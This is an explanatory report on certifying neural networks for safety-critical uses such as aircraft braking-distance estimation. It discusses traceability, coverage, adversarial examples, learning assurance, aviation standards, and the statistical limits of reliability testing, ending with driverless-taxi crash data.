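# Reliability and explainability of neural networks in safety-critical systems

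## What do reliability and explainability mean for a safety-critical neural network?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include aircraft controls, car brakes, power plant shutdown systems and many medical devices. Engineers now want to build parts of such systems from neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting them to examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Whoever proposes such a part must show that it is safe enough before it is used. The dispute over how to show this is about reliability, which concerns how rarely the part fails, and explainability, which concerns whether people can find out why it produces the output it does.

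### A network that estimates braking distance

A system on board a landing aircraft can warn the crew if too little runway remains to stop. Manufacturers compute the stopping distance with physics models that authorities have validated. These models need more memory and computing time than the aircraft's computers have available, as Ducoffe (2022) explained from work at Airbus in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*. Engineers therefore train a small neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate the physics model, and propose to use it on board instead.

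In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a doctoral thesis prepared with Airbus, Vidot (2022) examined one network of this kind from a research project. It has 15 inputs, ten of which describe whether each of the aircraft's four brakes is normal, altered, in emergency mode, burst or released. The inputs pass through a layer of 30 units and then a layer of 29 to produce a single number, the distance.

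Each unit does very little. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. In this network the function replaces negative totals with zero:

$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Without the nonlinear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. During training, a program compares the network's output with the physics model's answer on many examples (544,000 for a braking network that Ducoffe describes) and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

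If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Vidot's network contains 1,409 fitted numbers, which is very few by current standards. No engineer chose any of them, and none corresponds to a rule such as "a burst brake adds so many metres". The effect of a burst brake is spread over many weights and depends on which units the other inputs have switched on. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) grant that a printout of all the weights is an explanation of a sort, but one that nobody could understand or use except for trivial problems.

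Someone could write the rules for braking, since the physics is known. Vidot contrasts this with pedestrian detection, where no complete written description of a pedestrian exists, so example images have to serve as the specification.

### Opacity through complexity and through secrecy

People often call a neural network a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) separates two meanings of the phrase: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps secret. Vidot's network is a black box only in the first sense, because the analysis had access to every weight. Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict rearrest about as accurately,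 so the task does not seem to require a model that is hard to understand.

Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, but it doesn't make a complex network easier to understand. A regulator with the power to inspect a supplier's design can also get past secrecy without the design being made public.

### Reliability, operating conditions and robustness

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. To put a number on it, somebody must first decide what counts as a failure. For braking distance the two directions of error are far from equal. An estimate that is too long may cost the crew a usable runway. One that is too short may put the aircraft off the end of it, and Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, describe under-estimation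 as a potentially deadly hazard that certification authorities will not accept. Ducoffe accordingly calls a surrogate $\hat f$ of a physics model $f$ "(1−ε)-safe" if

$$P\big(\hat f(X) \ge f(X)\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

where $X$ is a landing situation drawn at random. The yardstick here is the physics model and not the runway. If the physics model is wrong, a surrogate can satisfy the formula and still mislead the crew.

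The formula also depends on where $X$ comes from, so engineers state an operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work and for which its makers give evidence. For the braking network, the domain would cover speeds, weights, runway states and brake states. It also includes the relations between inputs, which rule out impossible combinations such as Vidot's example of an aircraft with zero speed at 40,000 feet. A reliability figure does not apply outside the domain, and inside it the figure can change with the mix of conditions in the test.

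A neural network is robust if small or foreseeable changes in its input do not cause unacceptable changes in its output. Vidot tested one such change, brake deterioration. With everything else equal, worse brakes should never shorten the estimated distance. The analysis divided the input space into cells, and a mathematical solver determined whether the rule held everywhere, nowhere or in part for each pair of cells that differed in brake condition. The analysis then divided the doubtful cells into smaller ones and repeated the check. The first round showed that the rule failed in between 0.03% and 11.57% of the space. Five rounds, which took less than ten hours on a laptop, narrowed that range to between 1.39% and 1.61%.

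So the network has regions in which worse brakes yield a shorter estimate. This doesn't mean it errs in 1.5% of landings, because the calculation gives unusual combinations of brake damage as much weight as ordinary ones, and most aircraft land with four normal brakes. The result still shows engineers where the faulty regions lie, so they can arrange for something else to take over there. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024), a journal article on the same method, suggests that future regulations may make such proofs mandatory.

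Aviation engineers sometimes distinguish stability from robustness. Cofer (2023) uses "stability" for a network's response to small disturbances around the training data and "robustness" for its response to inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. The broader sense of robustness given above covers both.

### Certification and assurance levels

Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or an independent body, that a system meets stated safety requirements. Pagetti (2023) describes it as evaluating an argument meant to convince the evaluator that the system complies. Vidot condenses the European requirements for large aeroplanes into the demand that systems should safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. Neural networks fit badly into the usual form of that argument, but aviation's scale for grading failures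 is older than this problem and does not depend on it.

The scale starts from consequences. Engineers ask what the worst effect of a failure would be, and the answer fixes both how rare the failure must be and the assurance level, a grade that sets how much evidence the component needs. Vidot gives the European version:

| Severity of the failure | Effect | Assurance level | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
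|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety | E | No limit |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety | D | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety, possibly injuries | C | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | B | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths and loss of the aircraft | A | 1 in a billion |

For software, the assurance level sets how rigorous the development process must be, including which reviews, tests and documents the developer has to produce. It is not a reliability score, because, as Vidot points out, no accepted metric measures the quality of software as one does for hardware. The level also depends on the system around the network. A network that only advises a crew can do less harm than one that works the brakes, and a backup system may lower the level the network needs.

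Authorities do not always ask for a probability. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes an exception for brakes. Under a separate rule, a single failure in the brake system may at most double the stopping distance. The FAA considers that limit safe enough without an analysis of how often such failures happen, partly because the circumstances vary too much for anyone to determine a frequency.

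### Explanations, faithful and plausible

A model is intrinsically explainable if people can read its computation as its explanation. Rudin's three-rule list is an example, since the rule that produced a prediction is also the reason for it. Intrinsic explainability can also be partial. Gauffriau and colleagues build braking surrogates whose weights are never negative and whose nonlinear functions never decrease, so the output never falls when an input rises. An engineer can tell this from the design, but little else about the network.

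A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces afterwards. For the braking network, a second program might vary the inputs one at a time, record how much the estimate changes, and score each input's contribution to the result. Such a set of scores is called a feature attribution.

Explanations of either kind can be global, covering a whole model ("the estimate grows with speed"), or local, covering one output ("this estimate is long because the runway is wet"). Vidot lists designers, authorities, pilots and accident investigators as four groups in aviation who might want an explanation. Their needs will differ, since a pilot about to land can use a reason for one estimate, while an authority approving the system has to consider every estimate it could give.

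An explanation can be convincing without being true. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes, and its plausibility is how reasonable it seems to a person. For example, any pilot would find the explanation "the network lengthens its estimate whenever the brakes get worse" reasonable, but for Vidot's network it is false in about 1.5% of the input space, and those are the cases where a crew would need to know that it is false.

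Matching the model's outputs does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful either. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a stand-in model could reproduce most of the predictions using race, which the original model never uses. More generally, Sheh and Monteath argue that infinitely many explanations fit any single decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through one point, but only one describes the process that produced the decision.

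How much faithfulness matters depends on the explanation's purpose. Sheh and Monteath think that a service robot may do better to give its user an acceptable explanation than the true one. They require the true reason for accident investigation and legal compliance, and warn that users may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they are getting. Faithfulness matters most when a model has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. Suppose that every wet runway in the training data belonged to an airport that receives only heavy aircraft. A network could then use an aircraft's weight to predict whether the runway is wet, and fail when a light aircraft lands in the rain. An explanation that attributed the prediction to the runway's surface would sound right but hide the fault.

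Authors disagree on terminology. Rudin uses "interpretable" for models that people can read directly and "explainable" for black boxes with an explanation added afterwards. Sheh and Monteath, who complain that the field's terms have become overloaded, report that the readable kind is commonly called "explainable" or "transparent", nearly the reverse of Rudin's usage. Regulators have their own definitions. Here, "explainable" is the general term, "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" distinguish the two kinds, and "interpretable" means intrinsically explainable.

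### Reliable or explainable, both or neither

The two properties can come apart in either direction, and the braking task supplies a system for each combination.

The physics model is both reliable and explainable. Experts can inspect and vouch for its equations, and Vidot reports that such models pass qualification easily. The drawback of these models is that they are large.

An explainable method can be unreliable. An engineer could replace the model with the schoolbook formula for stopping distance, $d = v^2/2a$, where $v$ is the speed at touchdown and $a$ is the deceleration, fixed at a value measured on dry runways. Anyone can follow this formula, but it underestimates the distance needed on a wet runway. At 70 metres per second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, it gives about 820 metres. If a wet runway halves the deceleration, the aircraft needs about 1,630 metres.

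A newly trained network may be neither reliable nor explainable. Ducoffe's braking networks followed the physics model closely on average, but they under-estimated the braking distance in 55% of test cases after ordinary training, and in 53% after training with an error measure that treated over-estimates and under-estimates differently. A network that aims for the middle of the data will predict slightly too low about half the time. Under-estimates are the errors that matter here, and inspecting the weights doesn't reveal when they will occur.

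Ducoffe used a crude remedy, raising all the network's estimates by one fixed amount, large enough to remove every under-estimate in a separate set of examples. The share of under-estimates in the test set fell to at most 1 in 100,000, and a statistical argument bounded the true probability at 4 in 10,000, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the bound is wrong. These figures are per estimate, so they cannot be used directly as probabilities per flight hour. The shift also made the network less accurate, raising the mean squared error from about 5 to at least 94, even with training designed to limit the loss of accuracy. The shifted network is far more reliable in the sense that matters for safety, but it is just as opaque, because adding a constant to the output makes none of the weights easier to read.

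Collision avoidance offers a stricter route to the same combination. ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of other aircraft, uses a very large table of numbers as its decision logic. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, studied networks that compress this table to fit certified hardware. Where such a reference table exists, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes dividing the inputs into a finite grid and comparing the network with the table at every point, which does not require understanding the network's weights.

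## Why are neural networks hard to certify?

Checking a network against a reference table at every point works only for the few functions that have such a table. For other functions, aircraft certification depends on a chain of evidence from written requirements to code and tests, and a trained network breaks this chain in several places. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that two industry reviews concluded that existing methods cannot give enough confidence on their own. The reviews are the *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020) from AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, and *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* from SAE International, which writes engineering standards.

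### From requirement to tested code

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, publishes the same text as ED-12C. Developers write high-level software requirements based on what the system must do, then refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Each low-level requirement must trace up to a high-level one, or have a separate justification, and down to the lines of code that implement it. Each line must also trace back to a low-level requirement. A line that doesn't counts as a defect even if it is harmless, because nobody has assessed its purpose.

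Testers write tests from the requirements, not the code. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests executed. At Level C the tests must run every statement. At Level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Level D has only 26 objectives, compared with 62 at Level C, and requires neither structural coverage nor a trace down to the code.

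Other industries use much the same chain. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down chemical plants, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Both grade components as aviation does, and both rate techniques from "recommended" to "highly recommended" instead of making them compulsory. At their strictest grades, both highly recommend the coverage measure that DO-178C requires at Level A. IEC 61508 also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at any grade above the lowest.

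### The same function as a formula and as a network

The stopping-distance formula from the previous section can serve as an example. Suppose a requirement states that the software shall assume a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared on a dry runway and half of that on a wet one. A programmer might write:

```python
def formula(speed, wet):
    if wet:
        decel = 1.5
    else:
        decel = 3.0
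    return speed**2 / (2 * decel)
```

A reviewer can trace the line of code for wet runways to the requirement it came from. Suppose the programmer mistypes 1.5 as 15 in that line, and the testers forget to test a wet runway. The dry-runway test passes, but the coverage report shows that the wet-runway line never ran, so someone investigates, adds the missing test and finds the mistake.

Here is a network with two units for the same task. The weights are an illustration, chosen to stay within 75 metres of the formula for touchdown speeds between 50 and 80 metres per second:

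```python
UNITS = [(1.31, 0.00, -0.40, 1.65),
         (0.87, 0.80, -1.07, 2.49)]

def network(speed, wet):
    total = 0
    for a, b, c, v in UNITS:
        z = a * speed / 100 + b * wet + c
        if z > 0:
            total = total + v * z
    return 1000 * total
```

At 70 metres per second, the two-unit network returns 853 metres for a dry runway and 1,697 for a wet one, where the formula gives 817 and 1,633. The second unit switches on only when the runway is wet, and its four numbers together produce the effect of the wet-runway requirement, so no single line or number corresponds to that requirement. A patient reader can work this out for two units, but nobody can do so for the 1,409 numbers in Vidot's braking network.

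A developer could restore the trace and technically satisfy the rule by writing a low-level requirement such as "the second weight of unit two shall be 0.80". But this would defeat the rule's purpose, because reviewers could only tell whether 0.80 serves the high-level requirement by running the network.

Coverage works even less well. The single dry test at 70 metres per second runs every line of the network and takes the `if` both ways, because the first unit is on and the second is off. It therefore achieves full coverage, even by the Level A measure. If 0.80 is changed to 0.08, the dry test still passes and coverage is still full, but the network returns 853 metres for a wet runway, about half of what the aircraft needs. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can reach 100% coverage.

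Testers who worked from the requirement would have tried a wet runway and caught this fault in either version. If they forgot a case in ordinary software, a tool could often point it out, because the cases that matter tend to appear as branches in the code and the tool can list the untested ones. It can't do this for a network, because the cases lie in the weights and the code around them is the same short loop whatever the network does.

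Researchers have proposed coverage measures for networks that count units instead of lines of code. A natural choice is to count the patterns of on and off units, because within one pattern a network of this kind is a single linear formula. Vidot's network has 59 such units, so it has up to 2<sup>59</sup> patterns, or about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Many may never occur, but no test campaign could cover even a small fraction of them.

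The requirements at the top of the chain also change. When examples replace the written requirement, as in pedestrian detection, any flaws in the examples become flaws in the requirement. The mix of examples matters too, because doubling the share of wet landings in a training set changes the network's weights, whereas stating a requirement twice has no effect on a conventional program.

### What one test can stand for

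Testers cannot try every landing, so they divide the inputs into classes and try a few members of each. They assume that if a program handles one input of a class correctly, it handles the whole class correctly, which test theorists call the uniformity hypothesis. This is a safe assumption for the formula because all dry landings follow the same path through the code and use the same arithmetic. A correct result at 70 metres per second is therefore good evidence that the result at 60 is correct too. The borders between classes are visible in the code, and testers put extra tests there.

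In 1978, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described a companion assumption, the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that programmers write programs that are nearly right. The likely faults are therefore slips, such as a wrong sign or "less than" in place of "less than or equal to", and testers can plant such slips to check that their tests expose them. The hypothesis still applies to the loop in the network above, because a person wrote it, but not to the weights, which come from training. Training reduces the average error over the examples, but the network can still give wrong answers across a whole region of inputs, with no slip for a reviewer to find.

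Adversarial examples are the best-known evidence against uniformity in networks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2013. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence and altered it imperceptibly. The network classified the altered picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although a tester would have put both pictures in the same class.

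Their explanation starts from the weighted sum inside a unit. Suppose a unit has $n$ inputs with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and somebody shifts every input by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The sum then changes by

$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

If all the weights have the same size $m$, this equals $\varepsilon m n$. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically change the sum by only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The chosen shift therefore changes the sum $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as a typical random one. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the factor is about 388. Whole networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same effect to occur.

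The same arithmetic shows why ordinary testing misses these inputs. Adding random noise to a picture, even many times, will almost never hit the one direction that matters. The arithmetic also suggests that the problem is worse for cameras than for instruments, since the factor is below 4 for the braking network's 15 inputs. Even so, the proof about brake deterioration in the previous section showed rule violations in about 1.5% of that network's input space, so having few inputs does not guarantee uniform behaviour.

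How much adversarial examples matter for safety is debatable. A runway isn't designed to mislead a network that views it through a camera, and if random disturbances seldom cause errors, rain and dirt may seldom cause them either. Adversarial examples show that a correct output for one input doesn't guarantee correct outputs for similar inputs, but not how often a network will fail in service, which has to be estimated statistically.

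Shortcuts undermine uniformity in a different way, because the tester and the network divide the inputs differently. The imagined network described earlier uses an aircraft's weight to predict whether the runway is wet. A tester who treats "wet runway" as one class, and happens to test it only with heavy aircraft, will see only correct results. The network actually separates heavy aircraft from light ones, a distinction the tester had no reason to check. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that many adversarial examples have a similar origin, because networks rely on faint patterns that predict the label in the data but that people cannot see.

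### Which difficulties come from opacity

People often blame all of these difficulties on the network being a black box. We can check this by imagining the network replaced with a readable model learned from the same data, such as the three-rule list for predicting rearrest, and seeing which difficulties go away.

| Difficulty | Where it comes from | With a readable model from the same data |
|---|---|---|
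| Parts of the model match no requirement | Opacity | Largely disappears, since a reviewer can compare each rule with the requirements |
| Structural coverage says little | Opacity | Largely disappears, since each rule is a case to test |
| Similar inputs get unexpectedly different outputs | Partly opacity | Can remain, but a reader can see where the output jumps |
| Nobody can fully define the task in writing | Incomplete specification | Remains |
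| The data omit conditions or contain wrong labels | Data dependence | Remains, though a reader may notice an odd rule |
| Conditions in service drift away from the data | Changing conditions | Remains |
| The model keeps learning after approval | Continued learning | Remains, since each update calls for new evidence |

Four of the seven survive. The formula fitted to dry runways, for instance, was perfectly readable and still failed in the rain.

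Most of the difficulties listed by aviation bodies also concern something other than explainability. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 that learned systems differ from conventional software in that they depend on training data, their behaviour is difficult to describe fully in requirements, they are sensitive to changes in operating context and to model updates, and people may trust them too much or too little (EASA, 2026). Explanations are directly relevant only to the last of these. Explainability is one of six concerns in SAE International's gap analysis, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it.

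So even a perfect explanation would repair only the middle of the chain, leaving both ends unchanged. Explanations made after training could do less than the readable model in the table, because a reviewer would also need evidence that they accurately describe the network.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. EASA's guidance is less strict. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, developers should provide an appropriate level of explanation and, where a model can't be fully understood, add other safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

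### Moving assurance to data and learning

Defenders of neural networks reply that certification never depended on understanding everything. Certifiers examine how a company worked and how its product behaves, without knowing what the programmers were thinking, and DO-178C grades the rigour of a process. They add that cockpit systems already use numbers that have no individual requirements. An optimisation program computed the entries of the ACAS X collision-avoidance table, and no engineer wrote a rule for each one. On this view, a developer can make learning as disciplined as programming and present that discipline as the evidence for certification.

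EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company, worked on the idea together and published their first report on it in March 2020. EASA now calls it learning assurance. It consists of planned steps that give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the resulting model performs, generalises and withstands disturbance as required.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements descending to code on the left and tests rising on the right. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. After writing requirements for the learned component, the developer collects and checks data, trains the model, and tests it on data not used in training. The developer then writes the code that will run on the aircraft and must show that, on a small airborne computer, it behaves as the model did on the machines that trained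 it. The conventional process works again from this point because the trained model is an exact specification for the code.

Traceability means something different for a neural network, because its individual weights cannot be traced to requirements. Instead, the developer records the raw data, preparation steps and training run that produced the model on the aircraft, so that an investigator can trace an odd result back to its cause.

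Testers of conventional code use structural coverage to find lines that never ran. The operational design domain partly serves this purpose for a neural network, since testers can check which parts of the domain have no data. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that the developer must therefore describe the component's domain in more detail than the surrounding system's, with ranges and distributions for each parameter, and then compare the data with that description.

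This can reveal gaps that no coverage tool would find, but the number of combinations grows quickly. In Vidot's braking network, four brakes with five possible states each make 625 combinations. If engineers also divided each of the other five inputs into ten steps, there would be 62.5 million cells, more than a hundred times the 544,000 training examples that Ducoffe reports for a network of this type. Most cells would contain no examples, so the developer would have to argue that the network behaves properly between the examples, which is the uniformity hypothesis again. EASA's guidance addresses this by asking for quantified bounds on how well a model generalises.

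It is uncertain whether developers can meet such objectives. Werner and colleagues note that EASA specifies what to achieve but not which tools or methods to use. They tried their own procedure on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data, but the procedure covers only some of the objectives and would not support a complete case for approval. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports other researchers' harsher criticism that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment, and others not at all.

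Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned instead that the industry's draft standard concentrates on the development process and gives too little attention to evaluating the finished model. The FAA accepts a process-based standard, DO-178C, for conventional software. It may want more for neural networks because conventional development produces documents and code that people can review, whereas training produces weights that people can't interpret, however carefully it is done. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties they can measure without interpreting the weights, such as the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

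The FAA has tried its approach on a real product. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, proposed a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. The company submitted the network's design and operating domain, an account of its data and training, and test results, and the FAA agreed that evidence of this sort could show compliance. The project does not fully support Bezzecchi and colleagues' conclusion that existing processes can accommodate learned software, because the network only gives advice and is therefore a Level D component. At Level D, DO-178C requires no trace to the code and no structural coverage, so the objectives that a network cannot meet never applied.

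### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write the missing standard, which will be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. FAA and EASA staff take part. If both authorities recognise the standard, a manufacturer could follow one process for both markets, as it does with DO-178C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the draft as of August 2025.

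The draft keeps the existing standards and adds a layer between them. Its central unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. Developers write requirements for this unit, manage its data, train and verify it, and then pass it to the ordinary software or hardware process.

In conventional software, one wrong output under the stated conditions is a defect that somebody must fix or justify. In the committee's draft, safety depends instead on performance against thresholds and on how much error the requirements accept. A model that meets its thresholds counts as correct even if it gets some inputs wrong, and the surrounding system must be able to tolerate those errors.

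The first issue is narrow in scope, covering only models that learn offline from labelled examples and do not change in service. It therefore does not address the difficulty of certifying systems that continue to learn. The FAA makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" systems, and NASA confined its 2024 catalogue of certification evidence mainly to static networks trained offline. The draft also leaves out human factors and information security, and it goes no higher than Level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B, and EASA has said that it will not initially accept learned components at those levels.

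Level B begins where a failure can kill even a few people, so the first standard will not cover the functions for which the argument about opacity matters most.

Publication has also slipped repeatedly. An SAE ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave a target of the third quarter of 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. EASA cited the draft in the rules it proposed in November 2025, but those rules are not final either. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to the public's comments in September 2026.

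The guidance is already moving beyond what the standard will cover. In June 2026 EASA released a draft concept paper that adds systems that operate with little or no human intervention, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. The joint committee aims to publish a report in June 2027 on what its standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

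## How much reliability can be shown without understanding the model?

Engineers can gather the kind of evidence the FAA wants without interpreting a network's weights. They can run the network many times and count its failures, prove mathematically that it obeys a rule, or build a system around it that catches its errors. Each method has its own limits.

### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a network fails on a fraction $p$ of the inputs it meets in service, and testers try $n$ inputs drawn at random from the same conditions. If the trials are independent, the network passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the testers need so many trials that a network as bad as $p$ would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

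$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when $p$ is small, ln(1−$p$) is about −$p$. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials, all successful. If the network fails once, the required number of trials rises to about 4.7/$p$.

Hours can take the place of trials if the failure rate is constant over time. Aviation's limits then translate into the following test campaigns:

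| Severity of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit | Time for 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 years | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

Even the strictest limit leaves some risk across a fleet, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, each with one system that meets this limit, there is still about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and every aircraft has many such systems.

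In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways to avoid impractically long tests in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a slightly harder target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single unit that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the average wait would be 114 years.

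Developers normally fix each fault that testing reveals, but reaching the reliability target this way can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. The prospects are worse for a neural network because retraining can change every weight, whereas repairing a conventional program usually changes a few lines. The trials a network passed before retraining are therefore weaker evidence about the new version.

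The one exception is when a system receives inputs rarely and a computer can test it quickly. Testers can then cover centuries of service in a much shorter time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, could meet their target in about 1.3 years. Testing at that rate saves no time for a flight control system, which already handles ten or more inputs a second. The braking-distance network might be better suited to this approach, since an aircraft lands only a few times a day and testers can get the right answers from the physics model. A network that looks for pedestrians is harder to test this way because somebody has to label every test picture.

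### Evidence from before the test

Engineers rarely begin a test knowing nothing, and a good argument from design or experience might shorten it. Littlewood and Strigini examined this with Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for $t_0$ hours without failing should give it this chance of surviving another $t$ hours:

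$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so a system that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Prior belief in the system's reliability can improve these odds, but only if it is very strong. Littlewood and Strigini found that a 1,000-hour test can leave an engineer believing that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours only if the engineer essentially believed it before the test.

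A developer's record is one possible source of such belief, and process-based approaches such as learning assurance depend on it. The same kind of calculation shows how little a short record adds. If all $n$ of a developer's projects have succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes give 92%, even on the generous assumption that all the projects were alike, and hardly any developer has yet completed ten certified neural networks.

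Aviation's software standard avoids the problem by setting no numerical failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini object that authorities in effect require a very low failure probability and then accept "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody can demonstrate it. By contrast, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest grade, although the standard's guidance also describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate that way.

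Conventional flight software could not pass a three-billion-hour test either, so the arithmetic does not count against neural networks in particular. But conventional software comes with a full trace from requirements to code. Because a neural network has no such trace, the lack of a failure rate established by testing matters more.

### A driverless fleet's record

Road vehicles offer the best chance of a statistical demonstration, because human drivers set a much lower standard than airliners do and fleets cover long distances. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the 3/$p$ rule, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate the same rate, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5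 years to cover that distance.

That distance is only enough to show that the cars are no worse than people. If they are 20% safer, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it at 95% confidence. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so demonstrating the same improvement for injuries would take 161 million miles.

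Derek Jones criticized the size of the hypothetical fleet in an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers. He called the long durations silly and pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day, could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the RAND calculation concerned what a developer can show before mass use; a fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads would already have permission to be there.

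Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven about as far as the smallest RAND figure for deaths. In September 2026 it published results for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June. The human benchmarks come from police reports, and the analysts adjusted them to match the parts of each city where the taxis drive most.

| Type of crash | Driverless fleet, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
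|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. The fleet had about 180 injury crashes, regardless of fault, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gap. The benchmark could be wrong, since it includes an estimated correction for injury crashes not reported to the police, but it would have to overstate the human rate more than fivefold to erase the difference. The company publishes the identifiers of the crash reports so that others can repeat the calculation. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found a smaller but still large advantage over about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06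 for human drivers.

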